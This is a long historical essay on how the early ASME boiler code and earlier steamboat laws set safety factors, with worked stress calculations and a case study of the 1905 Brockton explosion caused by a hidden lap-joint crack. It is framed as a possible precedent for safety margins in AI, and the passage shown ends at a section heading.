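# Safety factors in the early ASME boiler code, and whether such margins could work for AI

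## What holds a boiler together and what a safety factor does

In 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) drew up a code for steam boilers. Its central rule limited the working pressure of a boiler to a fixed fraction of the calculated bursting pressure. The safety factor, then called the "factor of safety", is the calculated bursting pressure divided by the permitted working pressure, and the code set it at five for new boilers. Other rules specified the steel, seams, tests and inspections. The engineers who wrote the code could not calculate how a crack breaks a steel plate, because the theory for doing so, fracture mechanics, came decades later.

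That makes the code a possible precedent for artificial intelligence (AI). Developers and governments now set limits for AI systems, though nobody can calculate how these systems will fail either. One option is a crude margin, wide enough to cover some of the unknowns. Whether such a margin could work for AI depends partly on what it did for boilers.

### The parts of a riveted boiler

A steam boiler is a closed vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure, to drive engines or heat buildings. The most common kind in American power plants before the First World War was the fire-tube boiler. Shealy (1912), in *Steam Boilers*, a textbook for power-plant firemen, described the usual horizontal form as a steel cylinder, called the shell, lying on its side with a flat plate, called a head, closing each end. Boilermakers bent steel plates into rings, called courses, and riveted the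 rings end to end. Each course therefore had a lengthwise seam, where the edges of its plate met, and a girth seam, where it joined the next course.

Steel tubes two to four inches across run through the shell from one head to the other; a shell 42 inches in diameter might hold 34 of them. The fire burns on a grate under the front end. Hot gas passes along the underside of the shell to the back, then returns to the front through the tubes and goes up the chimney. Water surrounds the tubes and stands about three inches above the top row, and steam collects in the space above the water. Flat heads bulge easily, so the tubes brace the lower part of each head, and steel rods or braces, called stays, hold the rest.

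A few fittings guard against the fireman's mistakes. An upright glass tube, open to the steam at its top and the water at its bottom, shows the water level. A steam gauge shows how far the steam pressure exceeds atmospheric pressure. The safety valve opens to release steam at a set pressure. Many boilers also have a fusible plug, a metal plug with a soft core, screwed in near the lowest safe water level. Under *Appendix A-1* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, makers fill it with nearly pure tin that melts between 445 and 450°F. Water keeps the plug cool. If the water drops below the plug, the fire melts the tin, and the escaping steam gives warning before the boiler plates soften.

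Most of the danger comes from the water. At 100 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure, water boils at about 338°F instead of 212°F. When a shell tears open, the pressure drops almost at once, leaving the water some 126 degrees above its new boiling point. Roughly an eighth of it flashes to steam, and each cubic foot of water produces something like 200 cubic feet of steam. In 1889 the boilermakers Babcock & Wilcox, in *Steam*, reprinted estimates by the engineer Robert Thurston that a cubic foot of water heated under 60 to 70 psi holds about as much energy as a pound of gunpowder, and that an ordinary 60-horsepower tubular boiler at 75 psi holds enough to throw itself more than a mile into the air. The firm had a commercial interest in quoting him, because it sold a rival design that divided the water among small tubes.

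### The pull on the plates

We can find how hard steam pulls on the shell by picturing a ring one inch long from its middle, divided into an upper and a lower half. The steam pushes the halves apart, and only the metal at the two places where they meet holds them together.

The push on each half is the pressure times the diameter times the one inch of length. Newcomers tend to reach for the circumference, since the steam presses on all of it. Farm Collector, a magazine about old farm machinery, went back to an 1897 handbook to explain the error: much of the pressure on a curved wall acts sideways, and the push to the left cancels the push to the right. What remains is the same as the push on a flat strip as wide as the ring. With pressure *p*, inside radius *R* and plate thickness *t*, the force is *p* × 2*R*, and the two cuts expose an area of 2*t*. Stress is force divided by area:

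stress around the shell = (*p* × 2*R*) / 2*t* = *pR* / *t*

The steam also pushes the heads outward and so stretches the shell along its length. That force is the pressure times the area of a head, *p* × π*R*². A cut straight across the shell exposes a thin ring of metal with an area of 2π*R* × *t*. So

stress along the shell = (*p* × π*R*²) / (2π*Rt*) = *pR* / 2*t*

which is exactly half as much. Both results assume a wall so thin that the stress hardly changes from its inner face to its outer one.

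A boiler shell 48 inches in diameter, made of 3/8-inch plate and carrying 100 psi, has a radius of 24 inches, so the stress around the shell is 100 × 24 / 0.375, or 6,400 psi. The stress along it is half that, 3,200 psi, though this figure is a little high for a fire-tube boiler, whose tubes carry part of the load on the heads. Doubling the diameter at the same pressure and plate thickness doubles the stress, so large boilers need thick plates.

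A plain cylinder of uniform strength will therefore split along its length before it splits around its girth, so boilermakers put their best riveting in the lengthwise seams. Shealy gave the example of a 60-inch boiler whose girth seam had 44.2 percent of the strength of solid plate and whose lengthwise seam had 86.6 percent. The girth seam was good for 177 psi and the lengthwise seam for 173, so the lengthwise seam set the limit even though it was nearly twice as strong.

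### Seams

Solid plate can bear far more than 6,400 psi. Tensile strength is the pulling stress at which a sample of steel breaks, and the usual minimum for boiler plate was 55,000 psi. But rivet holes remove metal, and a shell is no stronger than its weakest seam. Joint efficiency is the strength of a riveted seam divided by the strength of the solid plate.

To find a seam's efficiency, engineers calculate the load at which it would fail in each possible way, then divide the lowest by the strength of the solid plate. One example in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations is a seam in quarter-inch plate with a single row of rivets 1 5/8 inches apart. A solid strip of that plate 1 5/8 inches wide would break at 22,343 pounds. With a rivet hole through it, the strip would break at 12,890 pounds. The rivet would shear at 16,332 pounds, and the plate in front of it would crush at 16,328. The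 plate between the holes would therefore fail first, and the efficiency is 12,890 divided by 22,343, or a little under 58 percent. Placing the rivets closer together would reduce the load on each one but leave less plate between the holes.

That seam is a lap joint, in which one plate edge overlaps the other and the rivets pass through both. A second row of rivets raises the efficiency to about 74 percent in the New York examples. In a butt-strap joint, the plate edges meet without overlapping, and rivets fasten them to covering strips, normally one inside the shell and one outside. A rivet that passes through both strips must shear in two places before it fails. With two rows of rivets on each side of the seam, the efficiency reaches 82 percent, and with four rows it reaches nearly 94 percent.

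The lap joint has another weakness that its efficiency doesn't measure. The overlap puts the shell slightly out of round, and steam pressure pulls the two plates toward alignment. The metal beside the seam therefore bends each time steam is raised and straightens when the boiler cools. Shealy warned that this often starts cracks under the lap, where corrosion widens them out of sight. A steam-tractor operator writing in Farm Collector said inspectors probably fear such a crack most, because he knew of no sure way to check for it without cutting into the boiler. In a butt-strap joint, he explained, steam from a cracked plate tends to leak past the outer strip and reveal the crack.

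### From bursting pressure to working pressure

The working-pressure rule puts these pieces together. A seamless shell would burst when *pR* / *t* reached the tensile strength, that is, at a pressure of tensile strength times thickness over radius. Multiplying by the joint efficiency allows for the seam. Dividing by the safety factor gives the highest pressure at which the owner may run the boiler:

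P = (TS × t × E) / (R × FS)

The California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916), which reprinted the whole ASME code, define the terms as follows:

- P is the working pressure, in psi above the atmosphere.
- TS is the tensile strength that the steelmaker stamped on the plate. The stamp carries the minimum for that grade, even if the sample did better.
- t is the smallest plate thickness in the weakest course, in inches.
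- E is the efficiency of the lengthwise joint, or of the metal left between a row of tube holes if that is weaker.
- R is the inside radius of the weakest course, in inches.
- FS is the safety factor.

The Iowa Administrative Code's *Maximum allowable working pressure for steel boilers* (2012) still applied the formula to power boilers installed before July 1983.

If the 48-inch shell is made of 55,000-psi steel with the 82-percent butt-strap joint, its calculated bursting pressure is 55,000 × 0.375 × 0.82 / 24, or about 705 psi. With a safety factor of five, the owner may run it at up to 141 psi. If he runs it at 100 psi, the safety factor is about seven.

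Inspectors use a hydrostatic test rather than bursting the boiler to check the 705. They fill the boiler completely with cold water and pump it above its working pressure, usually to one and a half times that pressure, according to *Construction and Design of Boilers*. Cold water barely compresses and does not flash to steam, so a seam that fails under test leaks or tears without an explosion. A pass at one and a half times the working pressure shows that the boiler had at least that margin on that day. The test does not check the rest of the calculated factor of five.

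### What the factor covers

Every term in the formula can be wrong, and the safety factor allows for these errors. The steel may be weaker than the strength stamped on it, and the riveting may be worse than the drawing specifies. Rust thins the plate over the years, gauges can read low, and safety valves can stick. The formula is also too simple. It assumes that the metal between the rivet holes carries the load evenly, but the stress is higher at the edges of the holes. It also assumes that the boiler is a plain cylinder. Farm Collector pointed out that a locomotive-type boiler, with its box-shaped furnace, dome and hundreds of stays, does not fit that description.

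A factor of five can absorb several of these faults at once. Suppose rust has removed a third of the plate's thickness, the steel is 10 percent weaker than assumed, poor riveting has cut the joint's strength from 82 percent of the plate's to 70 percent, and the true pressure is 10 percent above the gauge reading. Each fault reduces the margin in proportion, and together they lower it from 5 to about 2.3. By the formula, the boiler would still hold. It would also hold with a further fault that nobody had foreseen, as long as that fault did no more than halve the remaining strength. The great merit of a crude margin is that the people who set it don't need to know in advance which errors will reduce it.

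Officials also required a higher safety factor for boilers they trusted less. California's draft orders called for a factor of at least six on a newly installed boiler without the code stamp, the mark certifying that it met the ASME rules. The minimum was five and a half for a lap-seam boiler of unknown age. Iowa's general minimum for older boilers is four, but eight for horizontal tubular boilers with unbroken lap seams more than 12 feet long.

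The safety factor is measured against the stress that breaks the plate, but steel stretches permanently at any stress above its elastic limit. *Construction and Design of Boilers* puts that limit as low as 40 percent of the tensile strength in some pieces. A safety factor of five allows a working stress of 20 percent of the tensile strength, so the margin against permanent stretching may be only two.

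### What the factor does not represent

A safety factor of five cannot be turned into a probability of bursting without more information, because that probability also depends on how widely real boilers scatter around the calculated strength. If strengths follow a bell curve, a batch that averages only twice the working pressure, but is made so consistently that the standard deviation is 10 percent of the average, would have about three boilers in ten million burst at working pressure. If another batch averages five times the working pressure, but careless work and rust raise the standard deviation to 30 percent of the average, about four in a thousand would burst. Boilers in the second batch are thousands of times more likely to burst, despite their larger safety factor. Controlling steel, workmanship and corrosion narrows the scatter, while changing the safety factor does not.

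The formula omits some causes of failure. One is the strain that arises when part of a boiler is very hot and another part is still cold, which happens whenever the fireman raises steam. Babcock & Wilcox stressed this strain and warned that a hydrostatic test gives no protection against it. Another cause is low water, which can let the fire overheat a plate. The stamped tensile strength applies to cool steel, and an overheated plate may have only a fraction of it.

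A crack is the hardest case. If rust takes half the thickness of a plate, the engineer can put the new thickness into the formula and get a sensible answer. A sharp crack halfway through the same plate concentrates the stress at its tip, and whether it spreads depends on its length and on the steel's fracture toughness, which a tensile test does not measure. A large safety factor helps by keeping the general stress low, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much it helps. Cracks were common. According to Babcock & Wilcox, by 1888 inspectors from the Hartford company, a boiler insurer, had found 24,944 fractures in plates at or near the seams, 11,259 of them already dangerous.

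## Explosions and the first remedies, 1816 to 1904

The earliest steam engines put almost no pressure on their boilers. Steam entered the cylinder at about atmospheric pressure and condensed there, and the outside air pushed the piston into the resulting vacuum. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) describes boilers of that period with tops of lead or even wood, and a proposal for one with a stone shell. Some of these boilers collapsed under the pressure of the outside air.

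In a high-pressure engine, steam pushes the piston directly, so the engine can do without a condenser. This makes it smaller and lighter for the same power, which suited the shallow rivers of the American West. But the stress in a boiler shell rises in proportion to the pressure. According to *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013), a history of pressure-vessel failures, the first high-pressure locomotive ran at about 50 psi in 1804, and later nineteenth-century boilers ran at up to about 150 psi. Americans built high-pressure boilers for about twenty years before anyone in the country systematically tested the metal.

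### The steamboats

On June 9, 1816, the steamboat Washington was making a trial run near Marietta, Ohio, when one end of its boiler blew off and scalded the crew, who had gathered at the stern to haul in an anchor. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls this the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on western waters and 45 in the rest of the country. Routledge's *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports* puts the deaths by 1838 at more than 2,000.

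Two committees proposed remedies in 1817. In Philadelphia, a panel appointed by the city council could not decide why boilers exploded, but still recommended that every boiler have two safety valves, one of them locked against tampering, and that makers test boilers much as gunsmiths tested barrels. The state legislature ignored the advice. In London, a parliamentary committee investigating a fatal explosion of 1815 also asked for two safety valves and a test. Marten records that it wanted each valve set to open at a third of the test pressure. This gave a margin of three relative to a pressure the boiler had survived, rather than the pressure that would burst it.

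### The Franklin Institute experiments

In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the practical use of science, set up a committee to find out why boilers exploded. The committee had no money for experiments and planned to send out questionnaires. Then the Secretary of the Treasury, Samuel Ingham, read about its work in a newspaper and offered to pay for experiments. Alexander Dallas Bache, a scientist, drew up a list of them costing about $1,500. According to Invention & Technology, this was the first time the federal government had funded private research.

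Bache's group built two small boilers. One was a glass cylinder 14 inches long with brass ends, and the other was an iron cylinder three feet long and a foot across, set in a brick furnace. Thermometers measured the steam and water temperatures separately.

One respected engineer blamed explosions on overheated metal. He argued that when a boiler ran low on water, the bare plates stored so much heat that fresh water turned to steam all at once. The experimenters found instead that adding water lowered the pressure, and adding more lowered it further. Low water was still dangerous, because copper and iron with no water against them weakened with repeated heating and cooling.

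In an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia, the experimenters raised the pressure in a boiler gradually until it exploded. They found that a gradual rise could be as deadly as a sudden one, contrary to the belief of Western steamboat men that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler.

The group also tested safety fittings. French law required steamboat boilers to carry fusible plugs, but steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the plugs' alloy, making them unreliable. Bache enclosed the alloy in a tube that let heat through but kept the pressure off. Firemen checked the water level by opening taps called gauge cocks to see whether water or steam came out. According to a history quoted in the online discussion *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, the group found that these taps did not show the true level and that a glass tube was much more reliable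 if the fireman kept it free of sediment. A likely reason, offered by one participant in the discussion, is that water at high pressure flashes to steam as it leaves the tap, and only an experienced operator can tell the two apart.

A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure the strength of iron, steel and copper at high temperatures. The program took almost seven years. In reports of 1836 and 1837 the Institute recommended that the government inspect and certify boilers, set minimum standards for safety devices, operation and staff, and punish those who broke the rules. It also agreed with the common view that careless or incompetent engineers caused many explosions.

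The laboratory experiments used small boilers and did not explain how a tear starts in a plate or why it runs, but they established that ordinary steam pressure, rising slowly, is enough to destroy a boiler. This mattered for the choice of remedy, because extra strength would help if boilers exploded when pressure exceeded their strength, whereas nobody could say how thick a plate had to be to withstand a sudden detonation of unknown force.

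But the older theories lasted a long time. In 1866 a jury in Leicester, England, still accepted that steam had split into its component gases and exploded. Marten thought the real cause was a manhole that weakened the shell. He also reported that experimenters had more than once filled red-hot boilers with cold water without causing an explosion.

### The acts of 1838 and 1852

Congress took no interest in the Institute's recommendations at first. On April 25, 1838, the boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati. The boat carried more than 300 passengers, of whom 117 survived. The Senate had already approved a steamboat bill, and the House now agreed to act. In July Congress passed an act "to provide for the better security of the lives" of steamboat passengers.

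Under the act, a federal judge appointed inspectors when a boat's owner or master asked for them. They had to examine the boilers every six months and state whether, in their opinion, the boilers were "sound and fit for use". The owner paid each inspector five dollars. Congress prescribed no test, pressure limit or quality of iron, so two honest inspectors could disagree about the same boiler without either breaking a rule. It also did not tell customs officers to refuse a license when the opinion was unfavorable. Owners had to employ "experienced and skilful engineers", but nobody examined the engineers.

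Congress relied instead on punishment. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labor for manslaughter. In a lawsuit for damages, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Such penalties work best on people who know how to prevent the accident, but many steamboat men believed theories of explosion that the Franklin Institute had just disproved.

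In the eight months before the next law, seven steamboat explosions killed more than 700 people, according to the encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852*. This time the U.S. Congress set a numerical standard: a new boiler 42 inches in diameter, made of good wrought-iron plate a quarter of an inch thick, was allowed a working pressure of 110 psi. Inspectors had to rate every other high-pressure boiler by comparing its strength with that of this standard boiler. They also had to test each boiler hydrostatically once a year at one and a half times its working pressure.

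The act covered materials and people as well. Ironmakers had to stamp each plate with their name, the place of manufacture and the quality of the iron. Inspectors could take one safety valve entirely out of the crew's control. They examined engineers and pilots, licensed them for a year at a time, and could revoke a license for negligence. Anyone who deliberately overloaded a safety valve risked a $200 fine and 18 months in prison. Nine supervising inspectors, each paid $1,500 a year by the government, oversaw the local boards. If a board refused a certificate, the owner could not lawfully run the boat.

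Much of the act followed recommendations the Franklin Institute had made sixteen years earlier, but it left large gaps. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors*, an article from the time, pointed out that the act exempted ferries, tugs, towing boats and all steamers under 150 tons. Congress extended boiler inspection to tugs, ferries and freight boats in 1871.

Passenger steamers weren't safe either. In April 1865 the Sultana stopped at Vicksburg, Mississippi, to collect Union soldiers released from Confederate prison camps. Workmen there cut a bulging section out of a boiler and riveted a thinner plate in its place, finishing in about thirty hours. Thomson gives the boat's legal capacity as 376 passengers, and more than 2,000 probably boarded. The captain, who owned part of the boat, received $5 for each enlisted man and $10 for each officer. The 1852 act let passengers sue over such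 crowding for the fare and $10 a head, but only afterward. Early on April 27, north of Memphis, the boiler exploded and the boat burned, probably killing more than 1,500 people. The official inquiry blamed the poor repair, low water, and the rolling of the boat, which let water slosh away from hot metal and then back over it.

### Inspection as a condition of insurance

The steamboat acts did not cover boilers on land. *Boiler Explosions*, an 1869 editorial in Scientific American, estimated that land boilers outnumbered those afloat by hundreds to one, and said that they received almost no state supervision.

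British factory owners had already begun to organize boiler inspections themselves. In 1854 engineers and mill owners met in Manchester, and the next year they founded an association to prevent boiler explosions and save fuel. William Fairbairn, an engineer who had spent years testing iron plate, was among them. Members paid a subscription, and the association sent an experienced engineer to examine their boilers at regular intervals. Other British companies, including the one that employed Marten, later sold inspection together with insurance. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought this combination to the United States in 1866. It inspected each boiler before insuring it, and the owner could keep his policy only if he let the inspectors return.

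Insurance created a financial reason to inspect boilers carefully. Under the 1838 act, an inspector earned the same five dollars whether or not the boiler later burst, but an insurer that missed a dangerous defect had to pay for the damage.

Scientific American's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* reported the company's results for January 1871. Its inspectors made 522 visits and examined 1,030 boilers, 853 externally and 363 internally, and tested 106 under water pressure. They found 431 defects and judged 163 of them dangerous, or about one dangerous defect for every six boilers. Forty safety valves were overloaded. Fifty-four pressure gauges were faulty, with errors ranging from 15 pounds in one direction to 8 in the other, and four boilers had no gauge. Two engineers were drunk on duty. Another engineer objected to an examination, saying he had cleaned the boilers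 three days before, but the inspector found eight inches of sediment in one of them, packed so hard that he had to break it up with a hammer and chisel.

The owners of these boilers were willing to have them inspected, so other boilers in the country were probably no better. The company noted that nine serious explosions that month had killed 99 people and that it insured none of the boilers. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because one month is a short period, most boilers were uninsured, and careful owners were more likely to buy insurance. By 1888, according to Babcock & Wilcox, Hartford had counted 522,873 defects in 799,582 inspections, or about 65 per hundred. The rate was 42 per hundred in January 1871, but the rise may only mean that the inspectors had become more thorough.

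Marten gave the fullest case for regular inspection. He collected records of 1,046 explosions, most of them British, that had killed 4,076 people. He could assign a cause to 649, and no single cause dominated:

| Cause | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Worn, corroded or deteriorated plates | 145 |
| Excess pressure, often from overloaded or wedged safety valves | 137 |
| Faulty construction or neglected repairs | 125 |
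| Collapse of internal tubes | 119 |
| Low water, scale or a badly set boiler | 114 |
| Outside causes, such as lightning | 9 |

In a later paper on 219 British explosions between 1866 and 1870, he argued that periodic examination would have detected nearly all the faults responsible. He was chief engineer of a company that sold such examinations, and it is easier to call a fault detectable after the boiler has burst. But his list of causes supports him in part, because wear, scale and overloaded valves all develop after a boiler leaves the maker, and rules about new plate cannot prevent them.

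He also warned against relying on pressure tests, because old boilers known to be dangerously corroded had passed at double their working pressure. He thought the surest method was to examine every part frequently, inside and out, and he wanted owners to choose boilers that a man could get into.

### Where the safety factors came from

The plate strength in the working-pressure formula came from tests. In *An Experimental Inquiry into the Strength of Wrought-Iron Plates* (1850), Fairbairn reported experiments made mostly in 1838. He cut strips of plate with a narrow waist, hung them from a frame and loaded an iron lever until they tore. Yorkshire plate broke at an average of 25.5 tons per square inch, or about 57,000 psi. Derbyshire and Staffordshire plate broke at just over 20 tons, or about 45,000 psi. Strips were about as strong across the grain as along it. But the torn edges showed that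 many plates had split into layers, and some had streaks like steel running through softer iron. An engineer who knew only that his plate was wrought iron could easily be wrong about its strength by a fifth.

The English engineer Thomas Tredgold made an early attempt to derive a safety factor by reasoning in his treatise *The steam engine*. With the same fire, a small boiler heats faster than a large one, so when something goes wrong its pressure rises faster and the attendant has less time to act. Tredgold therefore made the "excess of strength" depend on the boiler's volume. A boiler holding 20 cubic feet for each horsepower should have twice the strength proper for its working pressure, and one holding *n* cubic feet should have 40/*n* times that strength. At 10 cubic feet per horsepower, the factor is four. He counted wear and poor shape separately because he considered them certainties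 to design for, not risks. The inverse proportion follows from his argument about heating, but he simply chose the starting value of two.

The 1852 act contained a safety factor without stating one. At 110 psi, the stress around its standard boiler is 110 × 21 / 0.25, or 9,240 psi. If the plate broke at 55,000 psi, the factor was just under six. The law that Congress passed in 1871, printed in *Regulation of Steam-Vessels*, stated the factor explicitly. The steam could stress a single-riveted boiler to no more than one-sixth of the tensile strength of its plates, and ironmakers now had to stamp that strength on the plate. The law allowed 20 percent more pressure if the lengthwise seams had two rows of rivets in drilled holes, since punching a hole damages the metal around it. Congress seems to have based the one-sixth limit on the pressure it had already accepted, though the match between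 the two laws may be a coincidence.

Both factors compare the stress with the strength of solid plate. At the seams the real margins were much smaller. For 55,000-psi plate and lap joints with the efficiencies given earlier, 58 percent for one row of rivets and 74 for two, they work out as follows:

| Federal rule | Factor on solid plate | Factor at the seam |
|---|---|---|
| 1852 standard boiler, 110 psi, one row of rivets | 6.0 | 3.4 |
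| 1871 limit, one row of rivets | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 1871 limit, two rows in drilled holes | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Mississippi towing and freight boats, 1872, 150 psi, one row of rivets | 4.4 | 2.5 |

The last row comes from an exception Congress made in December 1872, when it raised the standard pressure from 110 to 150 psi for boats that only towed or carried freight on the Mississippi and its tributaries. The iron on those boats was no stronger than the iron on passenger boats. They carried fewer people, which is a reason to accept more risk, but the statute contains no calculation supporting the 150 psi figure.

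Boilermakers exploited the same confusion between plate strength and seam strength. Farm Collector, drawing on engineering textbooks from around 1900, reports that American boilers normally had safety factors of three to five. Catalogs often advertised a factor of six, which usually referred to the plate before it was bent or riveted.

The textbooks gave reasons for a large factor. Matthias Forney wrote that a bar of iron or steel would return to its original length only if the load stayed below about a fifth of its breaking load. William Kent noted that a load applied suddenly stretches metal twice as far as the same load applied gradually. He advised a factor of at least six where the stress alternated between pulling and pushing, and perhaps as much as forty where loads were unpredictable, as in the crankshaft of a reversing engine. Robert Thurston wanted boiler plate that would stretch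 before it broke, even if it was somewhat weaker.

Such reasons can produce a safety factor of five. If metal begins to stretch permanently at 40 percent of its breaking strength, and a sudden load doubles the strain, the safe load is 20 percent of the breaking strength. But steam pressure usually builds slowly, and without the doubling the factor would be two and a half. The reasons explain why the factor had to be well above one, but not whether it should be three or six. The strength of the plate came from tests, while the safety factor came from experience of which boilers had lasted. Once a number was in a statute or a handbook, it stayed there by custom.

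### What engineers could measure in 1904

By the early 1900s boilermakers knew their materials far better than Fairbairn had. Soft steel had largely replaced wrought iron, whose quality could not be established even by careful analysis, according to Farm Collector's textbooks. Rolled boiler steel broke at 55,000 to 65,000 psi, a much narrower range than wrought iron. Buyers could limit its carbon, phosphorus and sulfur, and could heat a sample red-hot, cool it suddenly and reject the plate if the sample had hardened. Testing machines showed how far the steel stretched and where it stopped springing back.

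Engineers could also measure the effect of heat on a simple bar. If both ends are held fixed, each degree of warming produces a stress of about 190 psi. A part 50 degrees hotter than the metal holding it might carry an extra 9,500 psi, slightly more than steam pressure caused in the standard boiler of 1852. In a real boiler, the surrounding metal gives a little and the temperatures keep changing, so nobody could calculate the actual stress.

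The effects of repeated loading were even harder to predict. Engineers knew that repeated small shocks could snap an iron shaft that would have survived any one of them. Marten had described deep, narrow furrows in boiler plate beside the seams, where the metal flexed with each change of pressure. Some furrows went all the way through the plate. But no one could say how many times a given seam could be heated and cooled before it failed.

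Thomson notes that nineteenth-century inspectors had no real way to find such damage except by eye; gamma-ray pictures of metal came in the 1930s, and dyes that reveal surface cracks in the 1940s.

People could misjudge even a visible defect. At Aberaman, in Wales, people watched corrosive water from iron mines eat into a pair of boilers for years and did not think the damage dangerous. Both boilers exploded together in 1864. Cracks were even harder to judge. Hartford's inspectors found 47 fractures in January 1871 and called 25 of them dangerous, relying only on their own judgment.

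## The Brockton explosion and the Massachusetts rules, 1905 to 1910

Shortly before 8 a.m. on March 20, 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The Hartford company insured the boiler, and one of its inspectors had examined the inside less than three months earlier without finding a defect. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010), an online discussion among railway preservationists, reprints the account that Hartford published in April.

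About 400 people were working in the factory, half of them in the part that collapsed. Fire broke out within minutes, probably from open gas jets, and spread through dry wood, escaping gas and naphtha before rescuers could reach everyone in the wreckage. The collapse had broken the sprinkler pipes. Fifty-eight people died and another 117 were injured.

E. Kendall & Sons of Cambridgeport had built the boiler in 1891. It was a horizontal fire-tube design, 72 inches in diameter and 17 feet long, with a shell of four courses of 3/8-inch plate. Each lengthwise seam was a lap joint with two rows of rivets. An inspector examined the new boiler in the maker's shop and tested it with water at 150 psi, and its owners kept it insured and inspected from then on. By 1905 the factory had a larger boiler and used the old one as a spare. As far as Hartford could establish, nobody lit a fire under the old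 boiler between its last internal inspection, on December 28, 1904, and Sunday, March 19, when the factory shut down the larger one. The old boiler exploded the next morning.

The lengthwise seam of the rear course had torn open. That course stayed near its original position, while the rest of the shell flew 211 feet with the tubes inside it. The fusible plug required by state law had not melted, which counted against the usual explanation for such accidents, low water and a careless engineer.

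### The crack under the lap

Hartford concluded that the outer plate had cracked under the overlap. Such a crack starts on the face where the two plates touch and grows outward. An inspector can't see it from inside the boiler, because the inner plate covers it, or from outside until it breaks through. If the crack deepens evenly, it can weaken several feet of seam without leaking, since water escapes only when the crack breaks through the plate or reaches a rivet hole.

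At the inquest on March 29, five boiler inspectors testified as experts, two from the state and three from insurance companies. They agreed that lap joints were prone to these cracks and that no known test could detect them. The district attorney, Asa French, found nobody criminally responsible. He said that if anyone was morally responsible, it was "the man who devised this particular type of boiler".

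That conclusion suited the witnesses, who were boiler inspectors and would have shared the blame for a crack that someone could have found. But an accident in Australia later that year supports them. On December 5, 1905, a seam beside the firebox of a locomotive split near Thornton, New South Wales, and the steam fatally scalded the driver. Barraclough and Gibson (1911) described their investigation of the wreck for the railway in *Boiler explosions as affected by unsymmetrical riveted joints*. They suspected that the matching seam on the other side of the boiler had cracked too, so they examined it from the inside. It took them a couple of hours to find a single spot where a fine steel point would catch in a groove. Even after workmen removed the covering plate, the investigators thought nine out of ten inspectors would have passed the metal beneath. Bending that metal in a hydraulic press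 revealed a crack that ran from end to end and almost through to the outer surface.

Pressure testing had not helped either. The railway had tested the Thornton boiler at 175 psi in November 1904, a quarter above its working pressure of 140 psi. It burst thirteen months later, and most of the broken surface was old. Barraclough and Gibson thought that a pressure test would expose such a crack only in the rare case where the plate was about to fail anyway, and would usually make the crack worse. Some inspectors tapped the plate with a hammer and judged the sound, but two rows of rivets made that very uncertain. According to Farm Collector, the only reliable methods are to cut notches in the overlap to expose the hidden plate, or to X-ray the seam.

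Hartford had known about these cracks for years. In November 1897 a four-year-old boiler exploded at an elevator works in Rochester, New York, while running at its usual 90 psi. It killed the fireman and a Hartford inspector, Patrick Shields, who had arrived about five minutes earlier. In a letter printed in American Machinist, Hartford's president, J. M. Allen, blamed a crack hidden by the lap and said the company had found several similar cases. In January 1905, two months before Brockton, Hartford's magazine described another explosion, of a boiler with an old crack about five feet long (quoted in Austin, 2010, *1905 Lap Joint Boiler Explosion*).

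Inspectors therefore knew that some lap-joint boilers had a dangerous defect they could not find. They kept approving these boilers one at a time because each looked sound. A rule against the whole class of boilers could solve this problem where more careful inspection could not.

### The margin at Brockton

The working-pressure formula shows how strong the Brockton boiler should have been. The radius was 36 inches and the plate 0.375 inches thick. If the steel had the usual minimum strength of 55,000 psi and the seam had 70 percent of the strength of solid plate, a reasonable assumption for two rows of rivets, then

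bursting pressure = (55,000 × 0.375 × 0.70) / 36 = 401 psi

A safety factor of five would allow a working pressure of about 80 psi. Collins (1908), in the engineers' handbook *Boilers*, put the strength of boiler steel at around 60,000 psi, which would raise the bursting pressure to 437 psi and the working pressure to 87 psi.

Hartford did not print the working pressure, although witnesses at the inquest described the gauge reading a few minutes before the explosion. The safety factor for a sound boiler would have been:

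| Pressure | Safety factor |
|---|---|
| 80 psi | 5.0 |
| 90 psi | 4.5 |
| 100 psi | 4.0 |
| 120 psi | 3.3 |
| 150 psi (the test of 1891) | 2.7 |

If the maker followed the common practice of testing at one and a half times the working pressure, he built the boiler for 100 psi, with a safety factor of four. The engineer died in the explosion, and his widow said he had been unhappy about having to run the old boiler at a pressure it was not fit for. He may have been right, but even at 120 psi a sound shell would have been more than three times as strong as it needed to be.

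A rough calculation shows how a crack could use up such a margin. At 80 psi the stress around the shell is 7,680 psi, or 14 percent of the tensile strength. If a crack runs along the plate at an even depth, just clear of the rivet holes, the remaining metal must carry the whole load. Its average stress reaches the tensile strength of 55,000 psi when the crack is 86 percent of the way through and about a twentieth of an inch of metal remains. Halving the pressure to 40 psi doubles the safety factor to ten, but the plate then holds only until the crack is 93 percent of the way through, about a fortieth of an inch deeper. A lower pressure would also slow the crack's growth, but in 1905 nobody could calculate by how much.

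The Thornton boiler provides a check on this reasoning. Its iron plate was 9/16 of an inch thick, and Barraclough and Gibson calculated its safety factor as about five and a half. When it burst, the crack had left an average of only 1/16 of an inch of metal. At 140 psi in a boiler four feet across, the average stress on that metal was about 54,000 psi, and samples of the plate broke at around 50,000. The match is closer than this method should be expected to give, since the calculation ignores bending. Still, it suggests that the margin worked as intended for years, while the crack grew through eight-ninths of the plate. By the same calculation, the test at 175 psi would have burst the boiler only if less than a twelfth of an inch had been left. A boiler could therefore pass that test and then fail in service after the crack had grown by another fiftieth of an inch.

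A large safety factor therefore delays this kind of failure but does not prevent it, and the delay is useful only if someone finds the crack in the meantime.

### Lynn and the Massachusetts board

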